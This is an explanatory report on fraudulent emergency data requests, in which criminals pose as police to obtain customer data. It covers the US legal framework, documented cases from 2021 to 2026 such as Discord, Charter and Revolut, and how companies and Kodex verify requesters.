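# Fake emergency data requests and the conversation logs held by AI companies

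## What is an emergency data request, and why can it be faked?

In an emergency data request, police or another public authority ask a company for a customer's data without a court order because they say someone may die or be seriously injured. Phone companies, email services, social networks and the makers of AI assistants receive these requests. In the United States, a company may comply but doesn't have to. Criminals have learned to send such requests while posing as police. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a notice to private industry, reported a rise in posts about the technique on criminal forums, along with sales of stolen government email logins.

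The main US law here is the Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022), the Act bars companies that store people's messages from sharing them, with exceptions that include cases where the government compels the company to hand over the data and emergencies.

### The ordinary route

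Outside emergencies, an officer needs legal process, meaning a subpoena, court order or search warrant that obliges the company to produce the data. The type required depends mostly on whether the data are content or non-content. Content is what a person wrote, said or uploaded, while non-content data describe the account and its use, such as a name, email address, IP address or login times.

A subpoena is the easiest legal demand to get because no judge has to weigh the evidence first. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a section of the SCA, lets the government use one to obtain a customer's name and address, session times, length of service, assigned network address and means of payment, including any card or bank account number. Some agencies can issue subpoenas themselves where a statute allows it. Other subpoenas come from a grand jury or are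 issued in preparation for a trial.

Google requires a court order for further records, such as the sender, recipient and time fields of an email. A judge may sign the order only if the agency offers "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation.

To obtain content, the government needs a search warrant, which a judge issues on a showing of probable cause. Under the text of the 1986 law, however, it can in some circumstances obtain messages more than 180 days old with a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer. A federal appeals court has since held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their email, and neither Google nor OpenAI (2025), whose policy took effect in January 2026, makes an exception for older material. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United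 States* (2018) that police generally also need a warrant for a phone's location history, which is non-content data.

*Judge, Jury… Service Provider?* reminds prosecutors that a company is legally bound to comply once a judge has signed a warrant. Remy, Hansen and colleagues wrote the guide because companies sometimes object anyway.

Legal process takes time. An FBI agent testified in the New Mexico case described below that location data usually take at least a few days to arrive after the bureau seeks a warrant, and often two to four weeks. To keep data from being lost in the meantime, an agency can send a preservation request, which requires the company to keep what it has for 90 days, renewable for another 90. Google discloses nothing in response to such a request, according to its *Requests for User Information FAQs*. Fear of losing evidence is therefore a poor reason to skip the judge.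 But a preservation request cannot help a person who may die before the company answers the warrant.

### The emergency route

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) permits a company to give data to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The company's defence would also rest on good faith if a customer sued. The exception covers content as well as account records, but does not require the company to disclose either. According to *User Disclosure Requests*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, officers, including foreign ones, began sending emergency requests because the exception lets companies volunteer data.

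*United States v. Torres*, a federal case in New Mexico, shows how an emergency data request works. On the evening of September 8, 2019, a mother told police that her five-year-old daughter was missing. Officers found the man who had been looking after the girl and arrested him on unrelated warrants. The girl was not with him, and he had given conflicting accounts of when he last saw her. The next day, an FBI agent asked Google and Verizon for about three days of location data tied to the man's phones and accounts. The agent described the danger to the child in writing to Google and by phone to Verizon, and both companies released location data that same day.

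No judge reviewed the requests until 2023, when the defendant tried to keep the data out of evidence. The FBI had already had the data for more than three years. The judge ruled for the government, finding that the danger to the girl justified the requests even if they counted as searches under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches.

Generally, an officer attests to a danger and names the data that would help avert it. A company employee then decides whether to believe the officer and whether the danger is serious and imminent enough. If so, the company releases the data. OpenAI says it evaluates these requests case by case. The exchange can be very fast. In *State of Delaware v. Steven M. Snell* (2019), state police sent T-Mobile a written request at 5:58 p.m. and had located and arrested their suspect by 7:13. Snap, which runs Snapchat, keeps a team on duty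 around the clock that usually answers emergency requests within 30 minutes.

Google lists bomb threats, school shootings, kidnappings, suicide prevention and missing persons among the situations in which it may disclose user data. Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* describes similar cases. In April 2021 British police were looking for someone who had told a partner that they were attempting suicide. Meta supplied data, and police reached the person and arranged medical care. In November 2021 US officers found a person they believed was being held by kidnappers, and in March 2022 police in the Philippines found a minor they suspected was a trafficking victim. Meta chose these cases, and the reports of success come from the police, so they are weak evidence of how often the data made the difference. Still, they make it hard to argue that every such request could wait for a warrant.

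Users may not be told right away that a company has disclosed their data. Google normally emails a user before it answers a government request, but in an emergency it may delay the notice until it learns that the danger has passed. OpenAI reserves a similar right. The delay is reasonable because a notice could alert a kidnapper, for example, but it also means that someone whose data went to an impostor may have no early chance to object.

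### Why a fake can get through

A company that doubts a subpoena or a warrant can check it with the court. It cannot do this with an emergency data request, because no court issues it. The company has to rely on the sender's identity, which is hard to establish with so many police forces. KrebsOnSecurity (2022), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported roughly 18,000 police jurisdictions in the United States and tens of thousands worldwide. The reviewer may not know the department or its country's law. Access to one police email account is enough to abuse the system, because a request can then come from a genuine address even though the sender is not an officer.

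The reviewer also has little time, and the impostor sets the deadline. The FBI warned that criminals understand how urgency affects reviewers and use it to cut their analysis short. The obvious safeguard is a callback, in which the company contacts the agency through a number or address that it found independently of the request. A callback takes minutes at best and may take much longer if the agency is a small station in the middle of the night. According to the request, somebody could die during that delay.

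A reviewer who can't tell whether a request is real risks leaving a child in danger by refusing it, or giving a customer's details to a stranger by granting it. KrebsOnSecurity suggests that fear of refusing a real request may explain why companies grant such a large share of emergency requests.

A wrongful disclosure is probably also harder to notice than a wrongful refusal. A wrongful refusal leaves a grieving family and police who know which company turned them down, whereas a company can mistake a wrongful disclosure for a properly handled emergency, at least until the victim works out where the harasser got the address. Because officers send many genuine requests, a reviewer who treated every one with suspicion would keep delaying real rescues. Senator Ron Wyden, quoted in Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests*, acknowledged while calling for reform that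 nobody wants companies to turn away real emergencies.

In *Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) compared the emergency route to a backdoor in encryption, a deliberate weakness that lets police in and sooner or later lets criminals in too. The comparison is fair about who ends up using the route but less apt about how it works. A cryptographic backdoor opens for anyone who holds the key, whereas a person reviews an emergency request and can refuse it. The strength of the system therefore depends a great deal on what that person can find out in half an hour.

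### Fakes, forgeries, exaggerations and company reports

An emergency data request is fake if the sender has no right to make it or has invented the emergency. The sender may be a hacker using a police officer's email account. It may also be a private bounty hunter trying to locate a phone customer, as federal prosecutors alleged in a case The Daily Beast covered in *Feds Say Bounty Hunter Matthew Marre Used Suicide Hoax to Con Verizon*.

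A forged warrant or subpoena is a different fraud, because it imitates legal process and so claims to compel the company. Criminals use the same hacked accounts for both. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported on criminal services that use police email to send unauthorized subpoenas as well as customer data requests. The FBI observed that criminals use the terms interchangeably. The bureau itself listed one attempt on PayPal as a fraudulent emergency data request, although by PayPal's account the sender had submitted a bogus request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, the channel through which one country asks another for evidence. PayPal refused it. Wyden's 2021 bill would have required courts to digitally sign their orders, which would have made forged orders easier to catch but would not have helped against fake emergency requests, because they involve no court order.

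Sometimes a real officer exaggerates the emergency. Bernard Brody's *Police Misrepresentations to T-Mobile Result in Suppression of Evidence in Rape Case*, a law firm's summary of the Georgia case *State v. Gunsby*, describes an officer who told T-Mobile that her department's crime analysis division predicted a rape suspect would attack again that night. T-Mobile handed over the phone's location data and the subscriber's home address. The division turned out to be one person, whose name the officer could not recall. The trial court found that the officer had knowingly misrepresented the facts to avoid the warrant process, and the appeals court agreed that prosecutors could not use the phone records or what police found in the suspect's home.

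The ACLU's *New York Court Decision Highlights Yet Another Shortcoming* recounts *People v. Moorer*, in which police had a phone company locate a homicide suspect's phone. The police already knew where he probably was and had held off arresting him to build a better case. The court found no emergency but still admitted the evidence, because the SCA has no rule that excludes evidence obtained by misusing it.

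It can be hard to tell whether an agency exaggerated an emergency or described it in a hurry. In the New Mexico case, the defendant complained that the FBI had told Google of a kidnapping when, he argued, the law could not have treated him as a kidnapper. The judge did not think this changed anything, since the child was missing either way. Calling the agency back would not settle such a dispute, because the agency would confirm that it had sent the request.

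Finally, a company may contact the authorities without being asked. Snap, for example, voluntarily reports apparent threats to life, such as school shooting threats. The emergency exception also covers these voluntary reports, which is one reason people confuse them with responses to requests. By contrast, US law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to that center in the first half of 2026, against 28 emergency requests from governments. Company reports raise hard questions about privacy and about how well companies understand their users, but they involve no requester for a criminal to impersonate.

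A phone company that believes a false emergency may give away an address or a location, but an AI company could release conversation logs, which contain a user's prompts and the assistant's replies, along with attached files and saved memories. People may have written in them about their health, debts or marriages. Stanford CIS (2025) interprets OpenAI's description of content as covering both prompts and replies, and OpenAI's emergency policy has no separate, stricter rule for content. A single mistaken judgment could therefore release what would ordinarily require a warrant.

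## How have criminals used fake emergency requests to get people's data?

The publicly known frauds run from 2021 to September 2026. Court records or admissions by the companies support a few of them. For many others, the evidence comes from investigators who spoke anonymously or from the criminals, who may exaggerate to build their reputations and sometimes to sell a service.

Some impostors send requests from a real police or government mailbox they have taken over. Others set up an address that resembles the agency's and hope nobody looks closely. A lookalike is easier to catch in principle because a reviewer can compare it with the agency's real address, though American police forces make this harder by using many different email formats. A request from a hijacked mailbox passes this check, and the company may learn of the fraud only when someone at the agency says that no officer sent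 the message.

### The 2021 and 2022 wave

In March 2021, a user of a cybercrime forum offered access to a government email account in Argentina for $150, as a way to get customer data from companies such as Apple, Uber and Instagram. In April, the same person advertised a service that obtained the data for the buyer, at $100 to $250 per request. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) described the seller as a British teenager, then 14, who had founded a hacking group called the Recursion Team. The group also took over people's phone numbers (SIM swapping) and reported fake bomb threats or hostage-takings to send armed police to someone's home (swatting). The seller suggested that a buyer could target a girlfriend and might get private Snapchat pictures. The advertisement shows what the seller thought people would pay for, but not whether any buyer received such pictures.

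Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who sent fake emergency requests in mid-2021, three people with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg, whose story the South China Morning Post ran as *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials*. The three people believed that members of the Recursion Team had sent some of the requests, using hacked police email accounts in several countries. Snap received a forged request from the same hackers, but Bloomberg could not establish whether it supplied any data. Apple responded by pointing to its guidelines, which say it may contact an officer's supervisor to confirm that an emergency request is legitimate. Meta came close to admitting that it had been deceived, saying that it worked with police on suspected fraudulent requests, "as we have done in this case".

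Early in 2022, Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, responded to a fake emergency request by giving an impostor the internet address history of accounts linked to the phone number of an 18-year-old in Indiana. The request became public because the owner of a doxing site, where people publish others' private details to expose or frighten them, showed it to KrebsOnSecurity. Discord admitted supplying the data, but said it had verified that the request came from a genuine police account and had learned only later that a criminal had taken the account over.

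The same small circle included members of LAPSUS$, a group that broke into Microsoft, Okta, Nvidia and Vodafone and extorted companies over the data it stole. Researchers at the security firms Unit 221B and Palo Alto Networks told KrebsOnSecurity that the leader of LAPSUS$ had been a founding member of the Recursion Team. In March 2022 British police detained seven people aged 16 to 21 in connection with LAPSUS$. Later accounts, including the FBI's, attribute the fake requests to LAPSUS$, but the evidence better supports a link through shared members. According to Microsoft, LAPSUS$ got into companies mostly by other means, such as bribing their staff.

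These people also used fake requests against one another. The owner of the doxing site said the LAPSUS$ leader, who had bought the site and then sold it back at a loss, had planned to use such requests against him as part of a bet over which of them could expose the other.

Bloomberg's sources at first thought the main purpose was financial fraud, since knowing a customer's details helps a thief get past the security on an account. One of them also mentioned harassment campaigns. A month later, Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Duped by Forged Requests in Sexual Extortion Scheme* (2022) reported that criminals had used the data to harass minors and extort them sexually, citing four federal law enforcement officials and two industry investigators. Three of the six said Meta, Apple, Google, Snap, Twitter and Discord had complied with fake requests.

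*Tech giants duped into giving up clients' personal data*, a story reprinted in BusinessWorld, describes what happened to the victims. The companies generally released a name, a home address, an email address and an IP address, and some released more. The criminals used this data to break into accounts, or to befriend women and minors and then press them for sexual images. If a victim refused, the criminals might publish her family's details online. They swatted girls at home and at school, threatened to send images to friends and school administrators, and in a few cases pressured victims into injuring themselves. Many of the perpetrators were apparently teenagers.

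All six sources asked for anonymity, and they could not say how often a fake request had led to sexual extortion. But four of them were federal officials, and Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, spoke on the record about the abuse as an established fact. Google acknowledged that it had uncovered one fraudulent request in 2021 and quickly identified a suspect, but did not say whether it had released any data. Twitter and Apple declined to comment. *Fighting Fake EDRs With 'Credit Ratings' for Police* (Dissent, 2022) recounts another claim, that criminals frightened off a security researcher after getting his details from Twitter with a fake emergency request. Twitter had already ignored questions about that claim, which remains unconfirmed.

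The people who described the extortion to Bloomberg said customers can do almost nothing to prevent it, because even a strong password doesn't help when the company itself hands over the data. The best defence they could suggest was not to have an account. Allison Nixon, the chief research officer of Unit 221B, was nevertheless reluctant to blame the reviewers. She said that in her experience, every mistaken disclosure involved someone trying to do the right thing, and that the same freedom to act fast had let companies quietly save lives.

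### The men behind the Bangladeshi police account

One case from those months reached an American court. In March 2023 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Sagar Steven Singh, 19, and Nicholas Ceraolo, 25, and described them as members of a group called ViLE. According to the Justice Department's *Two Men Charged for Breaching Federal Law Enforcement Database*, the group collected people's personal details and posted them, or threatened to post them, on a website that one member ran. Victims could pay to keep their details off it.

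The charges covered two separate frauds. In the first, Singh and Ceraolo broke into a federal portal for sharing intelligence with state and local police, using an officer's stolen password and without having to deceive anyone at a company. The Justice Department did not name the agency, but KrebsOnSecurity (2023) had already reported that the portal belonged to the Drug Enforcement Administration and connected to 16 federal databases. Within a day Singh was using this access for extortion. He sent one victim their social security number, driver's licence details and home address, threatened their family, and demanded the login details for their Instagram accounts. He eventually told the victim to sell the accounts and give him the proceeds.

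Ceraolo was mainly responsible for the fake emergency requests. Prosecutors alleged that between February and May 2022 he used a Bangladeshi police official's email account to write to American social media companies. One platform believed his accusations against a subscriber and gave him the subscriber's address, email address and phone number, which another member of ViLE passed on to Singh.

Employees of an online gaming platform recognized the fraud and discussed it publicly, and Ceraolo told an associate that he would hack the company in revenge. At his request, the associate posed as a local American police officer and sent a forged subpoena to one of the platform's suppliers, asking for details about the people who ran the platform. The supplier did not provide them. Other reviewers may have noticed that employees who caught a fake request became targets. Ceraolo also used the stolen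 Bangladeshi police account to try to buy a licence for a facial recognition service that the public cannot use.

Ceraolo and Singh pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to commit computer intrusion and to aggravated identity theft. Neither pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy, which had exposed Ceraolo to up to 20 years in prison. The Justice Department's *Two Men Plead Guilty to Computer Intrusion and Aggravated Identity Theft* gives a sentencing range of two to seven years for the crimes they admitted. In 2025 Judge Frederic Block sentenced Ceraolo to 25 months and Singh to 27, both close to the minimum.

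*Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft and Computer Hacking*, the Justice Department's announcement of the sentences, quotes a Homeland Security official saying that the defendants had "even faked life-threatening situations" to get around criminal procedure. The rest of the announcement is almost entirely about the portal. The account of what happened at the two platforms therefore comes from the prosecutors' complaint, and the men's guilty pleas support it less strongly than they support the account of the break-in.

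### A market with advertised prices

Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told KrebsOnSecurity in 2022 that most criminal hackers seemed to consider the fraud too risky. He thought it required willingness rather than skill. On the forums, people were looking for someone else to send a request for them.

By 2024 more people were offering to send fake emergency data requests or to sell others the means to send them. An FBI notice from November 2024 gives several examples. In August 2023 someone was charging $100 to teach others how to send fake requests. In March 2024 a known criminal claimed to "own" government email accounts from over 25 countries. In August 2024 another was selling government accounts, including American ones, and offering to guide buyers through the process and supply real, stolen subpoenas.

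KrebsOnSecurity (2024) found a seller advertising a price of $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request on Russian-language and English-language forums. People associate this figure with the FBI notice more than any other, but it does not appear there. Like the seller in the FBI notice, this one claimed to control government mailboxes in more than 25 countries, and may be the same person. The seller warned customers that some attempts would fail and promised a full refund if no data came.

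Other sellers leave more of the work to the buyer. Some hand over the login to a hacked police mailbox and say the buyer is responsible for what happens next. Others claim to have accounts on the request portal run by the company Kodex, which, if true, would let a buyer bypass email.

The advertised price of a request was at least ten times higher in 2024 than in 2021. The later seller charged only for success, which may explain part of the gap. Gene Yoo, chief executive of the security firm Resecurity, told Bloomberg in 2022 that hacked police accounts sold for $10 to $50. Most of a $1,000 price was therefore for something other than the account, perhaps the seller's experience or willingness to risk prison. Companies may also have become harder to fool after the embarrassments of 2022, or sellers may have found richer customers. Two advertisements are too little evidence to tell which explanation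 is right or whether anyone bought the service at the advertised price.

Some of the criminals want to take money directly, without having to dox or extort the account holder. Matt Donahue, the former FBI agent who founded Kodex, told KrebsOnSecurity that prospective customers in finance and cryptocurrency worried about fake police orders to freeze accounts or even seize the funds in them.

### A false sheriff's office in Florida

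In 2025 Charter Communications, an American internet and cable company, received an emergency request that appeared to come from an officer at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. Within minutes it gave the sender a New York gamer's name, home address, phone numbers and email address. The sender belonged to a group that finds and sells people's private details to order. The group had used a lookalike email address and the names of real officers. Wired published the story in December 2025, and TechSpot summarized it.

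A member of the group told Wired that he was responsible and that it had taken 20 minutes. Charter declined to comment. The hacker also said that similar tricks had worked on Apple, Amazon and the video platform Rumble. He shared evidence of a reply from Apple containing a customer's iCloud account details, including a home address and phone number. Apple did not answer Wired's questions. Amazon contradicted him, saying it had noticed irregularities, blocked the impostor and since added safeguards. TechSpot reports no evidence for the Rumble claim beyond the hacker's word.

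He also claimed that the group had made as many as 500 such requests and had earned more than $18,000 in August 2025 alone. He said one customer had paid $1,200 for the identity of an alleged online predator. The documents, recordings and screenshots that Wired saw suggest a busy and organized group, but they do not confirm those totals. He may have told the predator story to make the business sound respectable, but the buyer chooses the target, and a company that has been fooled releases the same details whether that person is a predator, a former girlfriend or someone the buyer argued with in a video game.

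The same man said the group sometimes used forged search warrants to get text messages and call logs. If true, this is the most serious claim in the story, because text messages contain what people wrote, while almost all the other known disclosures were of account details. The group apparently chose between forged warrants and fake emergency requests based on the data it wanted.

The group also claimed to be negotiating with an American sheriff's deputy whose personal details had recently appeared online, offering to remove them if the deputy would rent out access to official accounts. Criminals could therefore use doxing to pressure police officers into giving them access to other people's data.

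### Revolut and the prosecutions of 2026

The widest release of data about individual customers came in September 2026. Revolut, a British financial technology company with more than 80 million customers, confirmed that it had given customer data to impostors who wrote from a real government email account. Martin (2026) reported in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account* that the impostors had sent emergency data requests. Revolut's statement mentioned only fraudulent requests for information and did not name the government agency. Images that the apparent perpetrators posted on Telegram pointed to an Italian address, but the Italian authorities Martin contacted did not respond.

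According to notices that customers shared, the data included:

- dates of birth, postal and email addresses and phone numbers;
- copies of passports and driving licences, with the selfies that customers had taken to prove their identity;
- bank statements, account numbers and withdrawal records;
- transaction histories, including Bitcoin activity.

The impostors appear to have targeted wealthy people, many of them in the cryptocurrency business. Mark Karpelès, who once ran the Mt. Gox bitcoin exchange, said he was among them. The Telegram account demanded money from Revolut to keep the data private. Revolut would not comment on any extortion attempt, but said that only a limited number of customers were affected and that it had told them directly.

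Another of them, the entrepreneur Marc Zeller, complained that the leak came just after Revolut had threatened to close his account unless he provided a lot of information. Financial firms have legal reasons to collect such information, so his anger at the demand may be partly misplaced. But he had a point, because an impostor can only get what the company has kept, and Revolut had kept far more than a name and an address.

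Two months earlier, a British court had imprisoned the man whom several investigators link to the 2021 advertisements. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) used leaked LAPSUS$ chats to connect the advertisements to Thalha Jubair, who would have been 14 or 15 when they appeared. Intel 471, a security firm, made the same connection in its own research. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Jubair and Owen Flowers, 18, pleaded guilty in June 2026 to the 2024 cyberattack on Transport for London, the city's public transport authority. In July each received five years and six months. SecurityWeek put the cost of the attack at £29 million.

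Neither sentence was for fake emergency requests. Jubair also faces American charges over at least 120 network intrusions, according to the Justice Department's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks*, but these concern events from May 2022 onwards, a year after the advertisements. A verdict in either case would not settle whether he wrote the advertisements.

The American complaint does contain one emergency request. According to The Record (2025), a cybersecurity news site, prosecutors allege that Jubair and others broke into the email system of the US federal courts in January 2025 and used a hijacked account to ask a financial company for the emergency disclosure of customer data. Prosecutors did not say whether the company complied. The use of a court account is worrying because a company would normally check a doubtful warrant with a court.

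Courts have dealt with few of these frauds partly because the people who commit them are so young. Nixon told KrebsOnSecurity that American prosecutors usually wait until a young suspect becomes an adult. Prosecutors in London said that British police had detained or searched Jubair and Flowers several times, and that each time the two were back among their online associates within 24 hours. In 2022 the owner of the doxing site had similarly said that the young seller of fake requests went straight back to the business after every arrest. The owner had fallen out with the LAPSUS$ circle and was not a neutral witness, but on this point his account fits what the court later heard.

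### What the known cases have in common

Most of the known disclosures consisted of names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses, which is roughly what a US agency could get with a subpoena. This information was often enough to harm the victims, even though it sounds minor next to a bank statement or a private message. Criminals can use an address to send armed police to someone's home, and a phone number can help them get into other accounts. A threat is more frightening when it includes the names of someone's parents. Doxing, extortion and swatting recur in the cases, and a stalker who deceived Verizon used the same kind of information to pursue a woman.

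Revolut is the clearest exception, and the forged warrants for text messages would be another if the hacker's claim is true. None of the reported disclosures included conversations with an AI assistant, but the reported cases are probably not typical.

Many fake emergency requests came to light because a criminal talked about them. The owner of a doxing site showed the Discord request to a journalist, a hacker played recordings to Wired, and the people who fooled Revolut posted about it on Telegram while asking for money. Others surfaced when police seized devices or employees spotted the fraud. A jealous husband who wants an address, or a private investigator with a paying client, has no reason to boast, and if they use the data quietly, the fraud may never be discovered.

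Having to persuade a judge does not always stop an officer from lying to get someone's data, but it puts the lie in a court file. In July 2026 a federal judge sentenced David Anthony Rodriguez, a former Los Angeles County sheriff's deputy, to 12 months in prison, as MyNewsLA reported in *Judge Sentences Deputy to Prison for False Search Warrant Application* (2026). Rodriguez had told a state judge that he needed tracking information for a robbery suspect's phone. The phone belonged to the estranged husband of a private client who was going through a bitter divorce.

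The number of undetected frauds could be large because companies answer so many emergency data requests. Meta received 21,700 in the first half of 2021, when Bloomberg's sources say the forgeries began, and provided some data in 77 percent of cases. If one in a hundred of those disclosures had gone to an impostor, that would be about 167 fraudulent disclosures in six months at one company. The true share may be much lower. The investigators who spoke to Bloomberg did not know the share and said companies had difficulty telling when someone had tricked them.

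## How do companies check a request, and how often do the checks fail?

Nearly all the checks companies run on emergency data requests are about the sender rather than the claimed danger. They range from a quick look at the email address to tracking an officer's behaviour across dozens of companies.

### Email addresses and signed forms

Apple's *Legal Process Guidelines* (2025) require US officers to send emergency requests from an official government or police email address. A rule like this, properly enforced, would have stopped the stalker who deceived Verizon in 2023. He used a made-up officer's name and a Proton Mail address, which anyone can open, according to *How to verify a law enforcement request*, a guide from Kodex, the company that runs the request portal. The news site 404 Media called Verizon's release of the data a massive failure.

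An official email address shows which mail system a message came from, but not who sent it. The request that fooled Discord came from a genuine police account. Matt Donahue of Kodex told KrebsOnSecurity in 2024 that over nine months he had contacted the US cybersecurity agency CISA more than a dozen times about hacked US government (.gov) addresses it had not known about. Looking up the agency in a directory adds little, since impostors usually use a real agency's name.

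Companies often also ask for a signed statement. Verizon requires an officer to certify in writing that someone faces death or serious injury and that the data is needed without delay, according to its *United States Transparency Report* (2026). An impostor can sign the form too, so the signature isn't evidence of identity. It is more useful against real officers who exaggerate, because a court can later compare the written claim with the facts.

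Under its *Legal Process Guidelines*, Apple "may" contact an officer's supervisor, but it doesn't have to. The requester also supplies the supervisor's contact details, so the check depends on Apple looking up the supervisor independently. An older edition of the guidelines, for agencies outside the United States, said Apple might contact the supervisor after producing customer data. The 2025 text for US agencies mentions this contact for any agency that seeks data. Apple may have moved the check earlier or only changed the wording.

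Apple sends its answers to the requesting officer's official email address. If a criminal has only disguised the sender's name, the data go to the real officer, who can report the fake request. This precaution doesn't work when the criminal controls the officer's mailbox.

Apple also tells the customer about an emergency disclosure after 90 days, unless it thinks the notice would put someone at risk or the case involves a child in danger. This is too late to prevent harassment, but the customer may be the only person outside the fraud who knows there was no emergency, so the notice may help the company discover a mistake its staff missed.

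### Calling the agency back

Kodex recommends making a callback to the main number on the agency's official website, asking for the investigator by name and confirming that they sent the request. This catches requests from lookalike addresses and most hijacked mailboxes, since a criminal who has taken over an officer's email does not usually control the station's switchboard. In *Cyber Intel Brief*, a warning from the threat-monitoring company Dataminr, Miller-Osborn (2026) advised companies to require a callback for every emergency data request.

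It is unclear how many companies check emergency requests. Verizon refers to an "established process" for them but doesn't describe it. Charter answered the false Jacksonville request within minutes, which left little time to speak to the sheriff's office.

Workload probably explains some of the reluctance. Verizon received 35,001 emergency requests from US law enforcement in the first half of 2026, or about 190 a day. If each callback took three minutes, the calls would take about 1,750 hours over the six months, which two full-time employees could cover. At 15 minutes each, including time on hold, Verizon would need about nine employees, plus more to cover nights and weekends. That cost is still small for one of the largest phone companies in the country, but a start-up with no night staff would find callbacks much harder to manage.

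A better objection to callbacks is that they cause delay. Kodex is too confident when it argues that 30 minutes of checking doesn't change the outcome of a real emergency. In the Delaware case, police arrested their suspect 75 minutes after writing to T-Mobile, and someone attempting suicide may have less time than that. Kodex's own guide estimates that manual verification takes anywhere from minutes to days, depending on callbacks. Kodex also sells a faster alternative to the phone, so it has reason to stress how slow callbacks are, yet here it plays down the harm of waiting. It seems fair to conclude that a callback is nearly always worth trying, and that companies need a rule for when nobody answers.

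Even a perfect callback confirms only that the agency endorses the request, not that the emergency is real. Kodex suggests also asking for a case number and details of the incident, and having a supervisor confirm the emergency. The supervisor's confirmation comes closer than any other routine check to testing whether the emergency is real. But the supervisor may know only what the officer has told them, and an officer willing to mislead a phone company may well have already misled the supervisor.

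### Request portals

A company with a request portal checks an officer's identity at registration. The officer then signs in to the account to submit requests and collect data. When KrebsOnSecurity compared companies' methods in 2022, Facebook, Microsoft and Google had their own portals, Apple and Discord took emergency requests by email, and Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile still used fax. Fax has no password to steal, but it gives even less evidence of who sent the request.

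Google must approve officers before they can use its portal, and an agency email address alone is not enough, according to TechRadar's *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive law enforcement portal*. Meta has long required officers to register before submitting requests. A trained team also reviews each request individually, including emergency requests, according to Meta's answers to common questions.

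A portal account proves only that someone once convinced the company they were an officer, and that the person now signing in has that officer's login. Officers change jobs, share passwords and use infected computers, and a thief with the right login looks much like the officer unless the portal checks for other signs.

A portal also protects customers only if the company stops accepting requests through weaker channels. *Kodex Global Keynote* (Donahue, 2026) lists Apple and Verizon among the companies that receive requests from officers in Kodex's network. Apple's guidelines from five months earlier still told US officers to email a form. Both may be accurate, because a company can use Kodex without moving its requests there. For example, Kodex offers a free tool for checking an email address against its network and a sign-in button that companies can add to their own portals.

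### How Kodex rates a requester

Donahue left the FBI in 2020 because he thought companies needed help telling real police from impostors, and he co-founded Kodex the following year. Its first big client was the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and an officer who wants a Coinbase customer's records has to register with Kodex first. By late 2024, 60 companies were routing all their law enforcement requests through Kodex.

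Registration with Kodex begins with an agency email address. Kodex then checks the applicant's credentials, device, network connection and links to the agency. According to Kodex's *Requester verification*, applicants with no warning signs clear automatically, and staff review the others. Kodex follows a US government standard for proving identity remotely. Kodex explained in July 2025 that an officer with an ordinary account needs additional verification to send emergency requests, and that it alerts the client company if an account without permission tries.

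The system also scores each requester, which Donahue has compared to a credit rating. Officers with a long record of valid legal requests score higher than someone sending an emergency request for the first time. In 2022 Donahue told KrebsOnSecurity that Kodex let a first-time requester's emergency request through if the email address was genuine, but warned the client that it was still trying to verify the emergency. Kodex then adjusted the score based on what it learned.

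Client companies such as Twilio and Coinbase cannot read each other's requests, but each can see whether the same officer or agency has approached another client, which internet addresses the sender used, and how old the email address is. Donahue pooled this information because impostors often used one email address to write to several companies, none of which knew the others had been contacted. Pooling is less useful to the first company an impostor approaches, because no other client has anything to report yet.

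Kodex now says it repeats its checks whenever an officer submits a request, looking at sign-in records and unusual behaviour and searching collections of stolen passwords for the officer's login. If a request fails these checks, it never reaches the client's reviewers. This is stricter than the practice Donahue described in 2022, when a doubtful emergency request reached the reviewer with a warning. The change stops a tired employee from approving such a request, but it also means reviewers can't correct the software when it blocks a genuine one. Kodex's description gives no figure for how often that happens.

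The score rates an account's past, so a criminal who steals a veteran officer's login inherits a good record, and a rural deputy handling a first kidnapping has no record at all. The checks on devices and stolen passwords therefore matter more than the score in the most dangerous cases. Kodex can flag a password once it turns up among stolen data, but a thief may use it sooner, and then only an unfamiliar device or odd behaviour would reveal the theft. Donahue has criticized police departments for failing to require logins that resist phishing, yet Kodex itself describes such logins as an option.

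Many real police departments must also be outside Kodex's network. Kodex reports that the network includes more than 15,000 government agencies on six continents and over 160,000 officers, but the United States alone has more police jurisdictions than Kodex has agencies. Kodex says that legitimate requests clear in seconds, which is plausible for an officer with a working account but hard to believe for an unregistered officer whose application goes to staff for review.

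None of these checks confirms that the emergency is real. Rodriguez, the Los Angeles deputy who lied to a judge, was a real officer. Kodex's guide suggests checking whether a request fits the officer's usual work, and gives the example of a small-town department that asks about accounts three time zones away. This is a sensible check that might catch someone like Rodriguez if the target lived far away, but it would also flag a small-town officer searching for a runaway teenager.

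The company that holds the data makes the final decision. Kodex's *The Infrastructure Behind Every Government Data Request* (2026) announced software that reads a request, identifies the data requested and helps to prepare a response, but a person at the company still has to approve each release. Kodex also says that Coinbase cut the time it spends verifying requesters by 99.9 percent. This gives reviewers more time to check whether the claimed emergency is real, but there is some risk that they will assume it is real because the officer has been verified.

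### Attacks on the portals

Once companies began to rely on portals, criminals tried to get accounts on them. In October 2023 the news site 404 Media reported in *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* that hackers had got into Kodex accounts. Screenshots from one account, which appeared to belong to a national police force, showed a page for creating a new request that listed companies including Meta, LinkedIn, Discord, Snapchat, Coinbase and Roblox.

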